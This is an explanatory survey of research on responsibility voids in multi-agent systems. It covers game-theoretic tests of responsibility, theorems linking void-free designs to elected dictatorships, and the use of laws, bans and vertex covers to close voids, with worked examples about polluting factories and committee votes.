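# Repairing multi-agent systems in which no one is responsible for a harm

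## What is a responsibility void, and what counts as repairing one?

A responsibility void is a harmful outcome of a collective decision for which no single participant is responsible. An investigator who checks the participants one at a time finds none that could have prevented the harm. The philosopher Hein Duijf, who wrote *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022), says suspected cases arise in collective decision-making and in artificial intelligent systems. Philosophers often cite such cases to argue that a group can bear a responsibility that does not reduce to the responsibility of individuals.

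Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies several decision-makers (people, programs or both) acting in one environment, instead treat a void as a fault in a design. It depends on who controls which decision, who acts when and who knows what, so a designer can look for it before anyone runs the system. Much of the recent work comes from Pavel Naumov of the University of Southampton and his co-authors. Their papers mostly use "responsibility gap" for a void, and "gap-free" for a design in which every harmful outcome has at least one responsible agent. "Void-free" means the same.

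### The game model

The model is a simple mathematical game with a finite set of agents, each of which has a finite set of actions. An action profile consists of one action for every agent, and it determines the outcome. The designer marks some profiles as harmful. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, define the game as a triple of the agents, their actions, and a "prohibition", which is the set of harmful profiles. The game has no payoffs, so the model includes whether an agent could prevent a harm but not whether it had any reason to.

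Whether a system has a responsibility void can depend on how the harm is worded. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three lakes and three factories. Each factory must dump its pollutant into one of the two lakes next to it, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. Suppose two factories dump into Lake B. If the harm is "the fish in Lake B die", either factory could have prevented it by using its other lake. If the harm is "the fish in some lake die", no factory could have guaranteed against it, because the other two share a lake that it does not touch, and they can both dump there. Mohsen and Naumov use the wider wording, which stops a factory from getting credit for saving one lake by endangering another.

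It also matters whether agents choose simultaneously or in sequence. In simultaneous choice, every agent acts without knowing what the others pick, as in a vote by paper ballot. In sequential choice, the agents act in order, and in the simplest version each one sees all the earlier moves. Authors usually draw a sequential design as a tree, where each branching point belongs to one agent, each branch is an action and each leaf is an outcome. Mohsen and Naumov also allow graphs with loops, so agents can return to an earlier situation.

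A strategy specifies what an agent does at each decision it controls. For an agent that acts once, at the same time as everyone else, a strategy is just an action. In a tree, it may be a list of instructions, one for each point where the agent might have to move.

### From "could have done otherwise" to a formal test

The test for responsibility comes from moral philosophy. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) gave the name "principle of alternate possibilities" (later authors mostly write "alternative") to the idea that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Researchers who study multi-agent systems interpret "could have done otherwise" strictly, to mean that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. When a harm occurs, every agent that had such a strategy at some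 point is counterfactually responsible for it.

That step departs somewhat from the philosophy, because the principle gives only a necessary condition for responsibility and the formal definition makes it sufficient as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), the ability to do otherwise is only one requirement among several, and someone who had it may still be excused by ignorance.

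More awkwardly, Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it. In his central case, a man named Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. If Black is put into the game model as a fixed part of the surroundings (the translation is an inference, not Frankfurt's), nobody is responsible under the counterfactual test. The model then has a responsibility void, even though Jones is responsible on Frankfurt's view.

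Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge these limits in a footnote and use the definition anyway. That seems a fair choice for engineering, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a verdict on moral guilt. The test tracks power, in that any agent it counts as responsible had a guaranteed way to stop the harm and did not take it.

### Two factories and a river

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Factories A and B each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river is enough to kill the fish. The factories choose simultaneously whether to dump. A profile (A, B) records their choices, with 1 for dumping and 0 for holding back. The fish survive only under (0, 0).

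Factory A has no action that guarantees the fish will survive. If it dumps, they die. If it holds back, B may still dump, and B's 20 kg is enough to kill them. By symmetry, B has no such action either. So nobody is counterfactually responsible under any profile, and the void is the set of all harmful profiles: (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

Jiang and Naumov express such tests as logical formulas. With *a* and *b* for the actual choices, A is responsible exactly when

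(a ∨ b) ∧ ∃x ∀y ¬(x ∨ y)

is true. The part before the ∧ requires that somebody dumped. The rest requires that A had some choice *x* such that, for every choice *y* by B, nobody dumps. That requirement fails: *x* = 1 is itself an act of dumping, and *x* = 0 does not help when *y* = 1.

The void comes from the quantities. With less pollutant in one or both factories, the same test gives quite different answers:

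| Stock of A and B | Profiles that kill the fish | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | (1,0), (1,1) | A |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | (1,1) | A and B |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | nobody |

With 10 kg each, both factories had a sure way to save the fish and neither used it. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which two or more agents are responsible for the same harm and each can blame the others. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, find it in the US Constitution. If Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao consider diffusion a defect in most settings because it invites a "circle of blame" and the bystander effect, in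 which everyone leaves it to someone else to step in. Mohsen and Naumov instead look for designs in which several agents are responsible for every harm, so that each can make up for another's failures. Closing a void can create diffusion, so a designer should decide beforehand whether diffusion would be a defect or a safeguard in that system.

When all agents act once and simultaneously, either every harmful profile belongs to the void or none does. If some agent has an action that rules out the harm, it did not take that action in any harmful profile, so it is responsible in all of them. If no agent has such an action, no one is responsible in any harmful profile, so all of them belong to the void.

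Sequential choice changes this if A chooses first and B sees the choice. Naumov and Tao find strategies by backward induction, working from the leaves of the tree towards the root. To find where B can prevent the harm, we first mark the harmless leaf, (0,0). We then mark a point where B moves if at least one branch leads to a marked point, and a point where A moves only if all its branches do. After A has held back, B can hold back too, so we mark that point. After A has dumped, both of B's branches end in dead fish, so that point stays unmarked. A moves at the root, and one branch from there leads to an unmarked point, so the root stays unmarked too.

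B is responsible for a harm if the path to it runs through a marked point, so B is responsible under (0,1). The same procedure for A marks no point on any path to a harm, because when A chooses, B can still cause one. No one is responsible under (1,0) or (1,1), and these two profiles are the void that Jiang and Naumov report for the sequential version.

### The other "responsibility gap"

The responsibility void in the river example concerns how the decision distributes power among the agents, and it would exist even if two sane adults ran the factories. This differs from two other situations called a "responsibility gap". In AI ethics, as Jiang and Naumov recount in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, the worry is that an autonomous system made the decision and lacks moral agency, so there is no one fit to bear the responsibility. Writers on group agency use the phrase for cases in which a group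 is responsible but its individual members are not.

A system can also have no void even though it is unclear whether anyone can sensibly blame the software responsible. Mohsen and Naumov imagine a company that lets one AI agent choose, for each of six factories, which lake receives its pollutant. The agent can always spread the pollutants evenly enough to keep the fish alive, so it is counterfactually responsible whenever they die, and the design has no void. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest in a footnote that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Closing a void would identify which agent's owner that is, but not settle whether the owner should pay for the harm.

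### What a failed check hands to the designer

A failed check produces a list of the void outcomes and, for each outcome, the reason each agent could not have prevented the harm. Either the agent had no power, meaning that no strategy of its own would have guaranteed prevention, or it had no knowledge, meaning that it had such a strategy but could not tell which one it was.

The same paper by Jiang and Naumov gives clemency for prisoners on death row as a case of missing power. In many US states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both the state clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose the prisoner is innocent and the board, which decides first, declines to support the petition. The governor could not have prevented the execution, because the governor cannot overrule the board. The board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused,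 so nobody is counterfactually responsible. If the board had supported the petition and the governor had refused, the governor would be responsible. The void therefore consists of the outcomes in which the board declines.

An agent may have had an action that would have prevented an outcome without knowing which action it was. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) illustrates this with a tied 2017 council election in Northumberland, England, which the candidates settled by drawing straws. In Naumov's model, one candidate holds a long and a short straw with only the ends showing, and the other pulls one. If he pulls the short straw, he loses. Pulling the other straw would have won him the seat, but he had no way of knowing which one to pull, so it would be silly to call him responsible for his defeat. When agents lack information, Naumov therefore also requires that the agent knew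 which action would prevent the outcome. Counterfactual responsibility with this added condition is called epistemic responsibility.

When the two factories choose at once, the reason is "no power" for both agents under all three profiles. A designer can learn more from the list by also asking what would have happened if one factory alone had switched, though this goes a little beyond the definition. Under (1,0), A would have saved the fish by holding back, but it could not count on that. The same is true of B under (0,1). Under (1,1), neither factory could have changed the outcome by itself. This is why showing B what A has done repairs the void under (0,1) but not under (1,1).

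### Changing the system, not the definition

Most people would probably find it absurd that A is not responsible under (1,0), since A killed the fish on its own. One response is to choose a different definition, and several exist.

An agent is responsible for *seeing to* a harm if its action made the harm unavoidable. In the simultaneous river example, either factory's 20 kg guarantees that the fish die, so A is responsible under (1,0), B under (0,1), and both under (1,1). This removes the void without making the fish any safer. Naumov's *Responsible Mechanism Design* counts an agent as responsible if it meets either the counterfactual or the seeing-to-it test, so the voids in that paper are smaller than they would be under the counterfactual test alone. Some voids remain, though. For example, if three factories with 20 kg, 10 kg and 10 kg choose simultaneously and only the two with 10 kg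 dump, the fish die. Neither of those two could have guaranteed the fish's survival, and neither alone made their death unavoidable, so nobody is responsible under either test.

Best-effort responsibility applies more widely. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate it with three people who vote simultaneously, under majority rule, on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat or ensured its death alone, but all three are responsible under this definition because each passed up the action that gave the cat its best chance of survival. The definition suits a single round of simultaneous choices, but Mohsen and Naumov do not see what would count as a best effort in the sequential designs they study.

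Other authors distribute responsibility across groups. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent is responsible if it belongs to a coalition whose joint strategies guarantee the outcome, and the strategies of the remaining members do not. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that credits each player with its average marginal contribution, then determines how much responsibility each agent bears. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) treats the absence of voids, for groups and for individuals, as an axiom that a rule for assigning responsibility might have to satisfy.

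Changing the definition of responsibility is legitimate, and on (1,0) the seeing-to-it verdict is closer to common sense than the counterfactual one. But a new definition leaves every agent with the same actions, the same information and the same inability to prevent the harm. A repair changes what the agents may do, what they control, what they can find out, or which agents are in the system. If a repair closes a void in the counterfactual sense, some agent on every path to a harm has had a guaranteed way to stop it, which matters for safety as well as for blame.

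The repairs come in five kinds:

- Forbidding actions: the designer bans certain actions outright, and an agent that takes one anyway answers for breaking the law (legal responsibility).
- Adding norms and sanctions: in a system that runs over many steps, the designer attaches obligations, prohibitions and penalties to the situations that may arise.
- Reassigning control: the designer moves decisions from one agent to another, so that somebody holds enough of them to prevent the harm alone.
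- Letting agents see or tell more: an agent that learns what the others have done may gain a strategy that it lacked, or find out which of its strategies works.
- Adding a supervisor: the designer brings in an agent that can make sure someone is always responsible, and that bears second-order responsibility (responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible) if it fails to.

The distinction between changing the system and changing the definition of responsibility is not perfectly sharp. Legal and second-order responsibility both change the definition by adding to the counterfactual test, but they also depend on the system's design. Legal responsibility depends on a ban that an agent broke, and second-order responsibility depends on a power that a supervisor held but did not use.

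### Two targets

A designer also has to decide what the repair should achieve. Shi and Naumov distinguish two aims in their work on laws, and both apply to the other repairs too. The first is to prevent the harm, at least while everyone obeys. The second is to ensure that someone is responsible whenever the harm occurs. For the two factories, the first aim rules out (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), while the second allows them as long as at least one factory is responsible in each case.

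Shi and Naumov argue for the second, weaker aim because ruling out a harm altogether restricts the agents' freedom more than necessary. Factories that can talk to each other may agree on a dumping plan that suits their production and revise it when production changes, whereas a law should stay fixed. Under the weaker aim, they can try to agree, and if the talks fail, at least one of them can still prevent the harm without anyone's cooperation, as long as the others obey the law. The argument is good when agents have something to gain from coordinating and people can live with the harm now and then, but it is much less attractive when nobody can undo the harm.

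If a law prevents the harm whenever everyone obeys it, the law also removes the responsibility void, because any agent who disobeys is legally responsible if the harm occurs. But a system without a void can still allow the harm. With 20 kg at A and 10 kg at B, the river has no void even without a repair, yet A can still kill the fish.

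## What must a design without voids look like?

With 20 kg of pollutant at factory A and 10 kg at factory B, the river has no void because A alone decides what happens to the fish. In a large class of designs, the only way to remove voids completely is to give some agent similar control. In a separate 2025 paper, Naumov and Tao studied processes with two possible outcomes and perfect information, meaning that every agent sees all the earlier moves. They proved that every outcome of such a process has a responsible agent exactly when every path through it contains a point at which some agent is a dictator, meaning that the agent can guarantee either outcome from there on.

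Naumov and Tao call this kind of design an "elected dictatorship." The process selects one agent, who then chooses among all the alternatives. It may select different agents on different paths, so nobody has to be in charge from the start.

### Why the theorem holds

The theorem uses the same backward induction as the river example. Call the outcomes 0 and 1. For an agent *a* and an outcome *o*, let G(a, o) be the set of points that we mark if we start from the leaves with outcome *o*. We mark a point where *a* moves if at least one branch leads to a marked point, and a point where anyone else moves if all branches do. Agent *a* can guarantee *o* at exactly the points in G(a, o). It is responsible for outcome 1 if the path to that outcome ran through G(a, 0), and for outcome 0 if the path ran through G(a, 1). It is a dictator at any point in both sets.

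One direction of the theorem is immediate. If a path contains a point where *a* is a dictator, *a* could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened, so *a* is responsible.

The following argument for the other direction is a reconstruction and may differ from the published proof. Suppose that every outcome has a responsible agent. Every path from the root has a first point where some agent can guarantee an outcome, since at a leaf every agent trivially guarantees the one reached. Suppose that *a* can guarantee 0 at this point and carries out its plan for doing so. While it does, no other agent can guarantee 1, because if both acted on their guarantees, the process would have to end in both 0 and 1. The process ends in 0, and since there are no voids, some agent along the way could have guaranteed 1. That agent can only have been *a*. The plan for 0 therefore always takes *a* through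 a point where it could switch and guarantee 1 instead. By following the plan up to the switch, *a* could already guarantee 1 from the start of the plan. Since it could also guarantee 0 there, *a* was a dictator from that point on.

This argument also helps a designer find the fault. In a void-free design, the first agent able to guarantee any outcome must be a dictator, meaning it can guarantee both outcomes. If an agent gets a veto, meaning it can guarantee only one outcome, before any agent is a dictator, some way of using that veto ends in a void.

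### A missile, a tied vote and a dean

Suppose a missile launches only if two officers agree, and the second decides after hearing the first. If the first officer refuses, no one is responsible for the missile staying in its silo, which is the same void as when the clemency board declines a petition. If the first officer agrees, the second becomes a dictator, and every outcome after that has a responsible agent.

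Suppose two committee members vote aloud, one after the other, and a chair decides if they disagree. Both vote yes. The second member could have voted no, but the chair might then have approved the proposal anyway. The first member had even less power to prevent approval, and the chair had no chance to act. No one is therefore responsible for the decision, and the same is true whenever the members agree. If they disagree, the chair is a dictator and is responsible for the result.

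A dean can close this void without any change to the committee's voting rule. Suppose the dean may hire a candidate, reject the candidate or pass the file to the committee. The dean can guarantee either result at the root, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee later decides, even unanimously. But this creates diffusion of responsibility, because if the members disagree and the chair decides, both the chair and the dean are responsible.

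Naumov and Tao prove that when agents move in turn, any design without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents it must be an outright dictatorship. The converse is false, since the dean's process is an elected dictatorship with diffusion. They mention that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and a dictator. With three or more voters, though, this works under the counterfactual test only because no voter can guarantee any outcome, so no voter is ever responsible.

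### What follows for repair

A designer who wants a responsible agent for both outcomes has to make somebody a dictator on every path. The obvious ways to repair the two-officer rule are to let the first officer launch alone, or to ignore the first officer's refusal and leave the decision to the second. Either repair removes the void but defeats the purpose of having two officers.

The repair can sometimes be less drastic. The committee could vote on who should decide instead of voting on the proposal. Every path would then end with one person who has a free choice, and all the members would still take part in the process. They would lose their direct say over the proposal, which may or may not matter to them.

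Often, however, the designer doesn't need any of this, because the theorem is about designs in which someone is responsible for good outcomes as well as harms. The two-officer rule has a void if the harm is a failure to launch, but not if it is an unwanted launch, since either officer could have stopped that. To avoid a void for a single harm, it is enough that on every path to the harm somebody could have blocked it, and a veto does that without making anyone a dictator.

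In the river example with 10 kg at each factory, both factories are responsible if the fish die. But neither can guarantee that outcome when they choose simultaneously, so there is no dictator. The only void is that neither is responsible if the fish survive, and few people would want to repair that. If A moves first and B sees its choice, B becomes a dictator once A has dumped. But no one is a dictator if A holds back, so the design still isn't an elected dictatorship.

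The theorem also fails with three outcomes, if a dictator must be able to guarantee every outcome. Suppose A can choose *x* or hand the decision to B, who then chooses *y* or *z*. If the outcome is *x*, A could have prevented it by letting B decide. If it is *y* or *z*, B could have chosen the other. Every outcome has a responsible agent, yet A cannot guarantee *y* and B cannot guarantee *x*, so neither is a dictator. The link between void-free designs and dictators is also looser without perfect information, when some moves are hidden.

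### Committee votes under milder tests

Guaranteed prevention is a demanding test because a voter can rarely guarantee anything. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees) uses a less demanding one. An agent is responsible for a feature of an outcome if its action was a necessary part of some set of actions that were together sufficient for that feature, and if it had another action available with a lower probability of contributing in this way. On this test, a voter in a large majority can be responsible even though the majority would have won without her.

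Voids remain possible. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central, and they go to different places. If each friend was equally likely to go to either place, neither could have made a failed meeting less likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for it.

Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure with at least three outcomes has a dictator if it has neither voids nor "fragmentation". Responsibility is fragmented when the responsible agents are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, the chair of a three-member hiring committee votes for Ben, and the other two members vote for Alice and Charlie. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair is responsible for both the hiring of a social choice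 theorist and the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for only the first, and the member who voted for Charlie for only the second.

So a void-free procedure without a dictator is possible on this test, but its members will sometimes be responsible for different things (fragmentation). Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to the alternatives, because a dictatorship wastes what the other participants know and a void lets culpable managers escape responsibility. They admit that fragmentation makes blame harder to compare, and so easier to contest. The theorem may also overstate the practical problem. It covers every feature of an outcome, however trivial (a candidate's baldness, say), although the proof does not need all of them. It also establishes only that some combination of actions produces a void or fragmentation, and that combination may never occur.

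*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) drops the probabilities. In its model, a committee answers a list of yes-or-no questions, a fixed number of votes settles each question, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. A member avoids responsibility for a decision if their vote "maximally avoids" it, meaning that no other vote would have avoided the decision in all the same cases and in some further ones. A void occurs when the committee makes a decision that every member maximally avoided.

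For example, three experts vote on whether a farm policy creates inequality among farmers, whether it produces a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy only if they find that it creates no inequality and their answers to the other two questions match. All three experts answer that there will be no inequality, that there will be a surplus, and that society doesn't need one, so the government rejects the policy. An expert who answered "no surplus" instead would have helped avoid the rejection if the others thought there was no need for a surplus, but made it more likely if they thought there was. No vote was clearly better, so no one is responsible for the rejection. Someone is always responsible for an adoption, however, because any expert who wants to avoid it can safely say that the policy creates inequality. A procedure can therefore be void-free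 for one decision and not for another, as in the river with 10 kg at each factory.

The surplus question causes the trouble because a yes sometimes counts for the policy and sometimes against it. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a decision has no voids if a yes to each question always counts in the same direction or makes no difference. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It suggests a repair that they do not discuss, which is to replace the last two questions with the single question "Does the policy produce what society needs?" That removes the void but can change the decision. Suppose one expert expects a surplus and a need for it, one expects only the surplus, and one sees only the need. Majorities then answer yes to both original questions, so the answers match, but two of the three experts would vote no on the combined question.

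Their result is useful for designing committees, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of prevention. They exclude procedures in which one member can overturn the unanimous answer of all the others, so under the counterfactual test no member of any committee they study is ever responsible for anything.

Cooperation can also rule out voids under another definition, Duijf's, in which a group is to blame for an outcome but none of its members is. If the members reason as a team, asking first what "we" should do, such a void can arise only if a member had a justified false belief about the facts or the members had no way to coordinate, as when one footballer passes left and her team-mate runs right. Cooperation therefore rules out voids if the members have an agreed plan or an obvious default to follow, and nobody has a good excuse for being wrong about the facts. Duijf finds no voids among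 competitors, partly because a collection of justified rivals can't be blamed as a group.

### Should the notion of responsibility change instead?

Someone unwilling to accept dictators can keep the design and choose a different test of responsibility. Apart from second-order responsibility, which needs a supervisor to bear it, the main candidates are "seeing to it" and group responsibility.

When agents move in turn with perfect information, the seeing-to-it test leaves no voids, provided that both outcomes were possible at the start. One of the moves made must have removed the last chance of the other outcome, and whoever made that move is responsible. This gives a sensible verdict in the missile case, where the officer who refused first saw to it that there was no launch.

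The test gives an odd result for the committee. When both members vote yes, the second vote settles the matter, so the second member bears all the responsibility simply because of the voting order. Agents that merely let a harm happen also escape responsibility under the test. If factories A and B each have 10 kg, and A dumps first and B follows, only B saw to the death of the fish, although A could have saved them by not dumping. Some voids also remain when agents choose simultaneously, as in the earlier example with three factories.

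Group responsibility closes more voids, but too easily. If any combination of actions would have avoided the harm, the group of all the agents could have avoided it, so every avoidable harm has a responsible group. A designer who applies this test cannot tell whether one factory could have saved the river alone or both would have had to act.

The group must also be the sort of thing that can bear responsibility. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins (2018) distinguishes three kinds of collective (diffuse, teleological and agential) and three kinds of responsibility (causal, moral and prospective), and explains why some of these collectives cannot bear some kinds of responsibility. A company with a board is a much better candidate for moral blame than two rival factories that share a river. Even with a company, somebody still has to divide the blame among its members, which requires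 a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

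## Can forbidding actions close a void?

In the river example with 20 kg at each factory, B cannot save the fish alone, because A may dump no matter what B does. If the designer forbids A from dumping, B has the same actions as before, but can now save the fish by not dumping, as long as A obeys.

Shi and Naumov study this repair in games where all agents act once, at the same time. In their model, a law is a set of banned actions. Agents can still take these actions, but doing so breaks the law.

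### When a law leaves no void

To see what a law achieves when everyone obeys it, we delete the banned actions from the game, along with every harmful profile that contains one. The law is useful exactly when no harmful profile remains, meaning that every harmful profile in the original game contains at least one banned action.

A law can also remove the void without being useful. Shi and Naumov hold an agent responsible for a harmful profile in two cases:

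- The agent's own action broke the law (legal responsibility).
- Nobody broke the law, and the agent had a lawful safe action, meaning a lawful action that rules out the harm whatever the others lawfully do (counterfactual responsibility).

The second case is easier to meet than the counterfactual test for games without laws, because a safe action now has to prevent the harm only when the other agents obey the law. The second case applies only when no one has broken the law, so if the law forbids A from dumping and both factories dump, only A is responsible.

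The key lemma is that a law is void-free if and only if it is useful or leaves at least one agent a lawful safe action.

Such a law is void-free because some agent is responsible in every harmful profile. If an agent broke the law, that agent is legally responsible. If everyone obeyed and harm still occurred, the law is not useful, so some agent had a lawful safe action. That agent cannot have taken it, since harm occurred, so it is counterfactually responsible.

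For the other direction, suppose a void-free law is not useful. Then there is a harmful profile in which everyone obeys the law. No one is legally responsible for it, so someone must be counterfactually responsible, and by definition that agent has a lawful safe action.

The designer therefore does not have to find a responsible agent for each harmful profile separately. If one agent has a lawful safe action, that agent is responsible for every harm that occurs without a breach, and lawbreakers are responsible for the rest.

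### From six bans to one

In Shi and Naumov's main example, three factories must each dump once in every three-day cycle. The river can take two loads a day, but if all three factories dump on the same day, the fish die. There are 27 possible profiles of chosen days, and three of them are harmful. Without a law, no factory can rule out the harm, since the other two may both pick its day. All three harmful profiles therefore belong to the void.

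A cautious local government could give each factory its own day, with B on day 1, C on day 2 and A on day 3. That takes six bans, two for each factory. The law is useful but stricter than it needs to be. Banning one factory each day is enough to prevent all three from dumping on the same day, so the government needs only three bans, such as A on day 1, B on day 2 and C on day 3. This law is minimal, because without any one of these bans, all three factories could lawfully dump on the day it covered.

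If the government drops the ban on C anyway, all three factories may dump on day 3, so the law no longer prevents the harm. The law is void-free, though, because C can safely use day 1, which A must avoid, or day 2, which B must avoid. Shi and Naumov name C as the factory responsible for a harm on day 3, but by their definition A and B are responsible too, since A can safely use day 2 and B can safely use day 1.

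The government can also drop the ban on B, which leaves only the ban on A for day 1. Day 1 is then the only safe day for both B and C. If it drops the last ban as well, the void returns.

| Banned days | Lawful plans | Lawful plans that spare the fish | Responsible if all dump on day 1 | On day 2 | On day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 2; B: 2, 3; C: 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | A, C | A, B | B, C |
| A: 1; B: 2; C: 3 | 8 | 8 | A | B | C |
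| A: 1; B: 2 | 12 | 11 | A | B | A, B, C |
| A: 1 | 18 | 16 | A | B, C | B, C |
| none | 27 | 24 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

If the government settles for a void-free law with one ban, the factories can choose among 16 plans that spare the fish, twice as many as with three bans. But two lawful plans now kill the fish. The one-ban law also allows diffusion of responsibility, because B and C can blame each other for a harm on day 2 or day 3. Under the three-ban law, exactly one factory is responsible for each harm.

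The one-ban law can also fail when a single factory breaks it. Suppose B and C both play safe and dump on day 1. If A breaks the law and dumps on day 1 too, the fish die. There is no void, since A is legally responsible, but the law has led B and C to choose the only day on which a breach by A kills the fish. Under the six-ban law, if any one factory breaks the law, at most two loads reach the river on the same day and the fish survive. The extra bans restrict the factories more but protect the river against a single lawbreaker, a benefit that a designer would miss by only counting bans.

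### One ban or two for the river

Return to the two factories with 20 kg each, and treat "A dumps", "A holds back", "B dumps" and "B holds back" as four separate actions. A law that bans only "A dumps" is void-free:

- Under (1,0) and (1,1), A broke the law and is legally responsible.
- Under (0,1), nobody broke the law. B could have held back, which would have saved the fish given that A obeyed, so B is counterfactually responsible.

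Preventing the harm outright takes two bans, for instance on "A dumps" and "B dumps". The harmful combinations (1,0) and (0,1) have no action in common, so a single ban cannot rule out both.

Here the weaker law has little advantage over the two-ban law. The only difference is that it lets B dump while A holds back, which always kills the fish. Shi and Naumov prefer void-free laws because such laws leave agents room to coordinate, but these factories don't need that room. Their only harmless plan is for both to hold back, which either law allows.

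Mohsen and Naumov's three-lake example gives a similar result if the factories choose simultaneously, though they do not consider laws, so this analysis is new. One ban is not enough to close the void, but two are enough if they force two factories to use different lakes and the third factory can reach the remaining lake. The third factory can then choose between a safe lake and one where its load kills the fish. A third ban would remove only the harmful option. Before choosing the weaker aim of closing the void without preventing the harm, a designer should therefore check whether it allows any additional harmless plans, as it does in the three-day example.

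Adding more bans can reopen a void that earlier bans closed. Suppose the law forbids A from dumping and also forbids B from holding back. The only lawful profile is (0,1). If both factories obey, the fish die and nobody is responsible. No sensible regulator would pass both bans together, but they could come from two regulators who do not consult each other, one protecting the river and the other forbidding B to store a dangerous chemical on its site.

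A new ban cannot reopen a void under a useful law, because every harmful profile already contains a banned action and still will after the designer bans something else. Under other laws, a new ban can reopen a void only by removing the last lawful safe action, because reducing what the other agents may do cannot make a safe action unsafe. A designer who relies on a void-free law should therefore record which actions are safe and keep at least one of them lawful.

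Additional bans can both close and reopen a void. Even so, Shi and Naumov prove that a designer can test whether a void-free law is minimal by dropping each ban on its own, without checking every smaller law inside it. Suppose a smaller void-free law exists. If it is useful, it stays useful when the designer restores all but one of the missing bans. If it relies on a safe action instead, the designer can again restore all but one, leaving out the ban on the safe action if that was among them. Either way, the resulting law is void-free and has one ban fewer than the original.

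### Bans as a vertex cover

The search for a small law is the same as a well-known problem in graph theory. For the two factories, we draw a point for each action and a line between any two actions that together kill the fish:

```
B holds back ——— A dumps ——— B dumps ——— A holds back
```

From left to right, the lines are the profiles (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1). A useful law has to include at least one end of every line. Such a set of points is called a vertex cover. The two middle points form a vertex cover, but no single point does, because the first and last lines share no end.

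To find a void-free law, we pick an action to make safe and look only at the lines that touch it. "B holds back" has one line, to "A dumps", so making it safe takes one ban. "B dumps" has lines to both of A's actions, so making it safe would take two.

The drawing also shows the reopened void. The bans on "A dumps" and "B holds back" cover the first two lines but not the third. The two actions on the third line are the only lawful ones left, and neither is safe.

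With more than two agents, a harmful profile can contain one action from each agent. A line joins only two actions, so we instead draw a loop around all the actions in the profile. The result is a hypergraph, and a vertex cover must include at least one action from each loop. In the three-day example, each day has one loop, which contains the three actions of dumping on that day. The loops do not overlap, so a useful law needs three bans.

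Suppose we want to make it safe for B to dump on day 1. Only the loop for day 1 matters. Besides B's own action, it contains "A dumps on day 1" and "C dumps on day 1", and banning either is enough. Shi and Naumov prove that, in general, the void-free laws other than useful laws are exactly those that leave some action lawful and cover every loop around it using other actions.

### How hard is it to find the smallest law?

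Checking a given law is easy. A program can test whether the law bans an action in every harmful profile and, if not, search the lawful actions one by one for a safe one. It can also quickly test whether the law is minimal.

A minimal law does not always contain the fewest possible bans. Suppose A's action *x* causes harm when B chooses *y* or *z*. A law that bans *y* and *z* is minimal because removing either ban would allow the harm, but banning only *x* would also prevent it. Finding a minimum law, one with the fewest bans, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

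The proof for useful laws turns any hypergraph into a game. If no loop contains more than *k* points, Shi and Naumov create *k* agents and give each of them one action per point. For each loop, they choose one profile in which the agents together take exactly the actions in that loop, and make it harmful. The useful laws of this game are the vertex covers of the hypergraph. Finding the smallest useful law is therefore at least as hard as finding the smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard.

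The hardness proof for void-free laws extends such a game by adding one agent and giving every agent a neutral action. The new agent can choose either the neutral action or a special one. The harmful profiles are defined so that no law on the original actions can make any of those actions, or the neutral action, safe. The special action is safe exactly when the law is useful in the original game. Because the proof requires the neutral action to stay lawful, it shows that finding the smallest void-free law inside a given law is hard, but it doesn't directly apply to designing a law from scratch.

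Even getting close to the minimum is hard. Shi and Naumov prove that, for three or more agents and any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a void-free law with at most |A| − 1 − ε times as many bans as necessary, where |A| is the number of agents. With ten agents, for example, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a law within 8.9 times the minimum unless P = NP. For useful laws and two or more agents, the factor is |A| − ε. The factors differ by one because the second proof uses an extra agent.

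Both results assume the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Khot considered puzzles made of many simple constraints and conjectured that it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can. Shi and Naumov adopt the conjecture in a footnote because they use a result on vertex covers that depends on it.

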